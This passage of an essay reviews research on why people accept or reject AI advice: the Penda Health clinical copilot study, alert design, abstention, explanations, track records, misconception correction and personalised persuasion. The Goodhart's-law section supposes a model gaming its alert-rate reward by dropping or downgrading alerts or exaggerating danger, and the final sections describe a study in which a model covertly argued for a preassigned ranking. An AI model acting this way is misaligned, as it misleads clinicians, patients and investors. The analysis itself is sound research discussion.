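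The most important of these was the software. In the first month, responses slowed down as more clinicians used the tool at once, and red alerts did not always appear, so coaching could not have helped clinicians follow the missing ones. Penda rewrote the code so that responses took under three seconds on average, and adjusted the alert thresholds. An infant with low oxygen died during that first month after the tool had produced several red alerts, and reviewers could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Clinicians also had a month of practice by March, which might have improved their use of the tool without any coaching.

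The statistical evidence for a larger effect is also weaker than it looks. The intervals for treatment errors overlap. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a rough test based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The same test gives about 0.04 for history-taking and 0.18 for diagnosis. The reduction in errors involving medical tests was slightly smaller in the second period.

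The fall in unresolved alerts is more convincing. The rate roughly halved in one group and barely moved in the other, so a change in the season or the mix of patients can't explain it. Faster and more reliable software could explain some or all of it. A better test would give every clinician the improved software and randomly choose which clinicians received coaching and rankings. The 2026 trial added no incentives, and officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts reviewed. That is consistent with software alone not being enough, though the trial measured adherence differently.

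OpenAI made the model behind the tool, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company advised on the tool's further development. Because of random assignment and blind rating, OpenAI's involvement is unlikely to have biased the main comparison, but it could more easily affect how the results are presented. The paper attributes the fall in unresolved alerts to both better software and active deployment, while OpenAI's summary credits only active deployment.

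### When the alert rate becomes the target

Penda used the share of visits with unresolved red alerts as its main measure of progress. This was a sensible way to find clinicians who had not noticed the alerts or did not understand them. But it measures whether the record still triggers a red alert, which is only loosely related to whether the patient received good care. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each final signal the model gave on that part of the visit.

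| Final signal | Treatment error | Diagnostic error | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 68.1% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 54.0% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| Green | 33.6% | 20.5% | 30.7% |

The signals are informative for treatment and diagnosis but contain almost no information for tests, so there is little reason to think that clearing test alerts improves anything. Even for treatment, the physicians found no error in about 32 of every 100 visits that ended in red, and they found an error in about 34 of every 100 that ended in green.

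A clinician ranked on this measure has a reason to clear all the alerts, including the wrong ones. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Clearing that alert could mean prescribing tablets the patient can't keep down. A clinician could also clear an alert by recording an examination that never took place. The physician raters would probably miss this, because they saw only the record. By the end of the study, the best-ranked tenth of clinicians had no unresolved alerts, but that figure alone can't show whether they gave excellent care or just did what the tool told them to.

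The study contains a possible sign of this problem. When two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the records, their ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be due to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians with the tool had been revising their notes to satisfy one language model, and other language models may rate the same features highly. But the models also agreed with the physicians more than the physicians agreed with each other, so they may have been more consistent raters.

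The measure would be much worse as a training reward, because the model decides both when to raise an alert and when to withdraw it. Suppose it raises red alerts in 40 of 100 visits and clinicians resolve 20 of them. If it learned to mark the other 20 yellow, the unresolved rate would fall from 20% of visits to zero without any change in care. The alerts it dropped would be the ones clinicians tend to resist, which may include the most important. It could also learn to turn green after any edit, or to exaggerate the danger so that clinicians comply. A penalty for manipulative tactics, like the one in the courtroom experiments, might discourage the exaggeration but would not stop the model from dropping alerts.

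Penda used GPT-4o with written instructions and did not train it this way, so these are risks of a possible next step. It would be safer to measure results by having independent clinicians review a random sample of all visits, including those with no alerts, and by counting a justified refusal as a success. This would be slower and more expensive, and the ratings would still be noisy. The physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

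### Asking for what is missing

People who consult chatbots about their health often leave out symptoms the model needs, and clinicians also omit information from their notes. AI Consult raised a red alert if vital signs were missing, and it reduced errors most in history-taking.

However, alerts can easily demand too much of clinicians. Early versions of the tool raised so many alerts about details missing from patients' histories that acting on them all would have transformed how the clinics worked. The alerts also called for children's blood pressure readings, which Penda doesn't routinely take, and for tests the clinics did not offer. Penda loosened these thresholds to avoid alert fatigue.

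Embarrassment can also keep people from giving an advisor the facts. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by So, Sussman and Yang on what people will disclose about their finances. People were willing to tell an advisor about a medical emergency, but less willing to mention frivolous spending. They rated human advisors as more competent than AI, but fear of being judged was a reason to tell an AI more.

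### When to give advice and when to stay silent

Penda first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed that this was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. When the check ran too early, the tool flagged notes the clinician was still writing. Penda therefore chose to run it when the clinician moved on from a section. It also chose GPT-4o over reasoning models that might have answered hard questions better, because a slower answer would often have come after the decision. Without the green signal, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

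An advisor can also stay silent when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to this in a series of personal finance decisions. One group's AI system advised on every decision, while the other group's advised on only some and explained that it was selective. The researchers chose the silent cases at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference between the groups came from how people reacted to the selectivity.

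People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when it was selective, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgement. With constant advice, the self-described experts became less receptive over time even though the advice was always sound, and selective advice reduced this decline. When the advisor is silent, less confident people have to make a hard decision alone and wonder why it had nothing to say. A system for specialists could therefore reasonably advise less often than one for the public.

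### Letting people adjust the advice

People are more willing to use a recommendation if they can change it a little. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, with a bonus for accuracy. Of those who had to either use a model's predictions unchanged or ignore them, 51.1% chose to use them. Of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% did. This replicates a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, which used a different task.

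The model usually predicted better than the participants, so most of their changes made the predictions worse. But 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, which suggests that they used the model and corrected some of its mistakes. Letting people adjust the advice within limits may be a good compromise when half of them would otherwise ignore it entirely. In medicine, this would suit a starting dose that can safely vary better than a course of antibiotics that has to be completed.

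Advice can influence people even when they are free to adjust it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment in which participants received AI recommendations with different levels of risk. They followed the recommendations only in part, but those given the more aggressive one still chose riskier portfolios. Two general-purpose models given identical information could recommend materially different portfolios, so someone's pension could depend on which chatbot they asked.

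### What explanations do

An honest explanation of a recommendation may not make people more likely to follow it. In the bicycle study, some participants saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other facts. The charts did not significantly increase the share who chose the model, though the study could have missed a modest effect.

Explanations can also increase reliance on wrong advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites one study in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether correct or incorrect, and another in which explanations improved understanding without changing reliance. It also cites work on interfaces that make people think harder before accepting an answer, where the designs that reduced over-reliance most were also the least liked. A developer who relied on user ratings would probably reject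 those designs.

In reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI system gave a wrong answer to a question that each participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. When the AI could only state its answer, 17% of people switched to it, but when it could discuss the question, 42% did, so the extra explanation made people less accurate here.

Arguments for the truth were more persuasive in some cases. In people's first conversations, which were about questions they felt sure of, the system persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where they had little confidence, it was about equally persuasive either way. Explanations seem to help people tell good advice from bad mainly when they already know enough to check it, and the people who most need advice often lack that knowledge.

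### Showing the advisor's record

An advisor can also show people how often it has been right. The earlier results from Jones and colleagues showed that people learn from an advisor's record only if they see the correct answers. This held even for the questions they felt least sure about. Without this feedback, a system that had just been wrong four times in a row persuaded them 89% of the time, and one that had been right four times persuaded them 90%. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%.

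Feedback helped a great deal, but people still followed a system that had failed four times in a row more often than not. Trust also started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than building up from scepticism. In another of the experiments, people followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human ones 65%. For members of the public, a track record may therefore do more to prevent over-reliance than to raise adherence, though professionals who override sound advice may need one to raise theirs.

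The record has to be fair. In Penda's training sessions, clinical leaders presented real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert and the care had improved. The colleagues who promoted the tool also discussed its limits. But successes alone can't show how often the alerts are wrong. A fairer session would draw cases at random and include some in which a clinician was right to reject the alert.

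### Correcting false beliefs with facts

When people reject advice because they believe something false, an AI system can try to correct the belief openly. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested this on ten common misconceptions about money, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Participants rated their agreement from −100 to 100, explained why they held the belief they endorsed most strongly, and then discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers had given the model finance professors' reasons for thinking the belief was mistaken.

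Agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement that people also discussed with a chatbot, and the change remained ten days later. On average, people ended up near neutral instead of rejecting the misconception. Ross and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, where conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% and the effects lasted two months.

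The second experiment tested whether conversation alone could correct a misconception. A model instructed to correct it reduced agreement with the misconception by about 49 points compared with an unrelated task. A model instructed only to discuss it had no detectable effect on average, but left 27.6% of people more convinced, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. One reason may be that GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent, and supported several of the misconceptions when the researchers questioned it directly. A chatbot meant to be neutral can therefore do harm by presenting a mistake as a reasonable opinion.

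Talking down to people also weakened the correction. In the third experiment, arguments pitched at a person's own level of financial knowledge moved them by about 54 points. Arguments pitched well below it moved them about half as far, and people found them less convincing. Arguments pitched above their level worked about as well as matched ones. Simplifying advice for everyone could therefore make it less persuasive to better-informed people.

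These results have important limits. People rated their own beliefs and may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The researchers also excluded many participants. In the second experiment, they excluded 24% of those who talked to the correcting model but only 1% of those who talked to the neutral one. Participants were not told that the statements were misconceptions. A fully open advisor would say at the start that it thinks the belief is wrong, and the experiments did not test whether that changes the effect.

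Most importantly for the adoption gap, Ross and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed how they saved or invested. They acknowledge that financial education has often improved people's knowledge without changing their behaviour. Rahman and colleagues cite recent work on political conversations with AI in which attitudes and actions did not necessarily change together. Until someone tracks what participants do with their money, Ross and colleagues' dialogues are evidence only that AI can correct a belief, which is one of the steps between advice and action.

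### Personal details that sway people who notice them

An honest advisor needs to know about a person's circumstances, but the same facts can make any recommendation more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues studied this with 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, without regard to the companies' merits or the participant's views. The information about the companies supported any of the six possible rankings.

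For half of the participants, the model linked its arguments to details of their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. The researchers separately varied whether the model matched its tone to the participant's personality. Neither kind of personalisation changed the assigned ranking or the evidence about the companies.

Personal details raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and moved people closer to the model's ranking. Matching their personality had no clear effect. People changed their rankings even though they noticed the personal details. They rated the advice as much more tailored to them (5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39) and felt that it had influenced them more (5.20 compared with 4.46). They did not rate the model as more trustworthy, more intelligent or more likely to be right, so a developer who checked only whether users trusted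 the system would have missed the effect.

The choices were hypothetical, and the personal details made no detectable difference to people's ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company. The experiment also didn't vary whether people noticed the personalisation, so noticing may have helped them resist, but not enough to cancel the effect. Rahman and colleagues cite other experiments in which labelling a message as AI-generated, disclosing that it was personalised, or warning people about a biased writing assistant also failed to remove the influence.

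Participants could see the method but not the aim, because the model presented the ranking as its own judgement. They learned only afterwards that the researchers had chosen it in advance, and many might have resisted if they had known. Rahman and colleagues recommend that an advisor disclose what outcome it is arguing for, whose goal that serves and which personal facts it has used. They also suggest showing people the argument both with and without personalisation, and letting them remove details about themselves. The study did not test these safeguards.

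The study also suggests a distinction between using personal information to choose a recommendation and using it to argue for one. A doctor who learns that a patient works on roofs, for example, may recommend a drug that doesn't cause dizziness. In the stock experiment, what people revealed about themselves could change only how the model argued for its recommendation, not the recommendation itself. An auditor could test an AI advisor by altering the personal details in a conversation and checking whether the recommendation ever changes, or only the argument for it.
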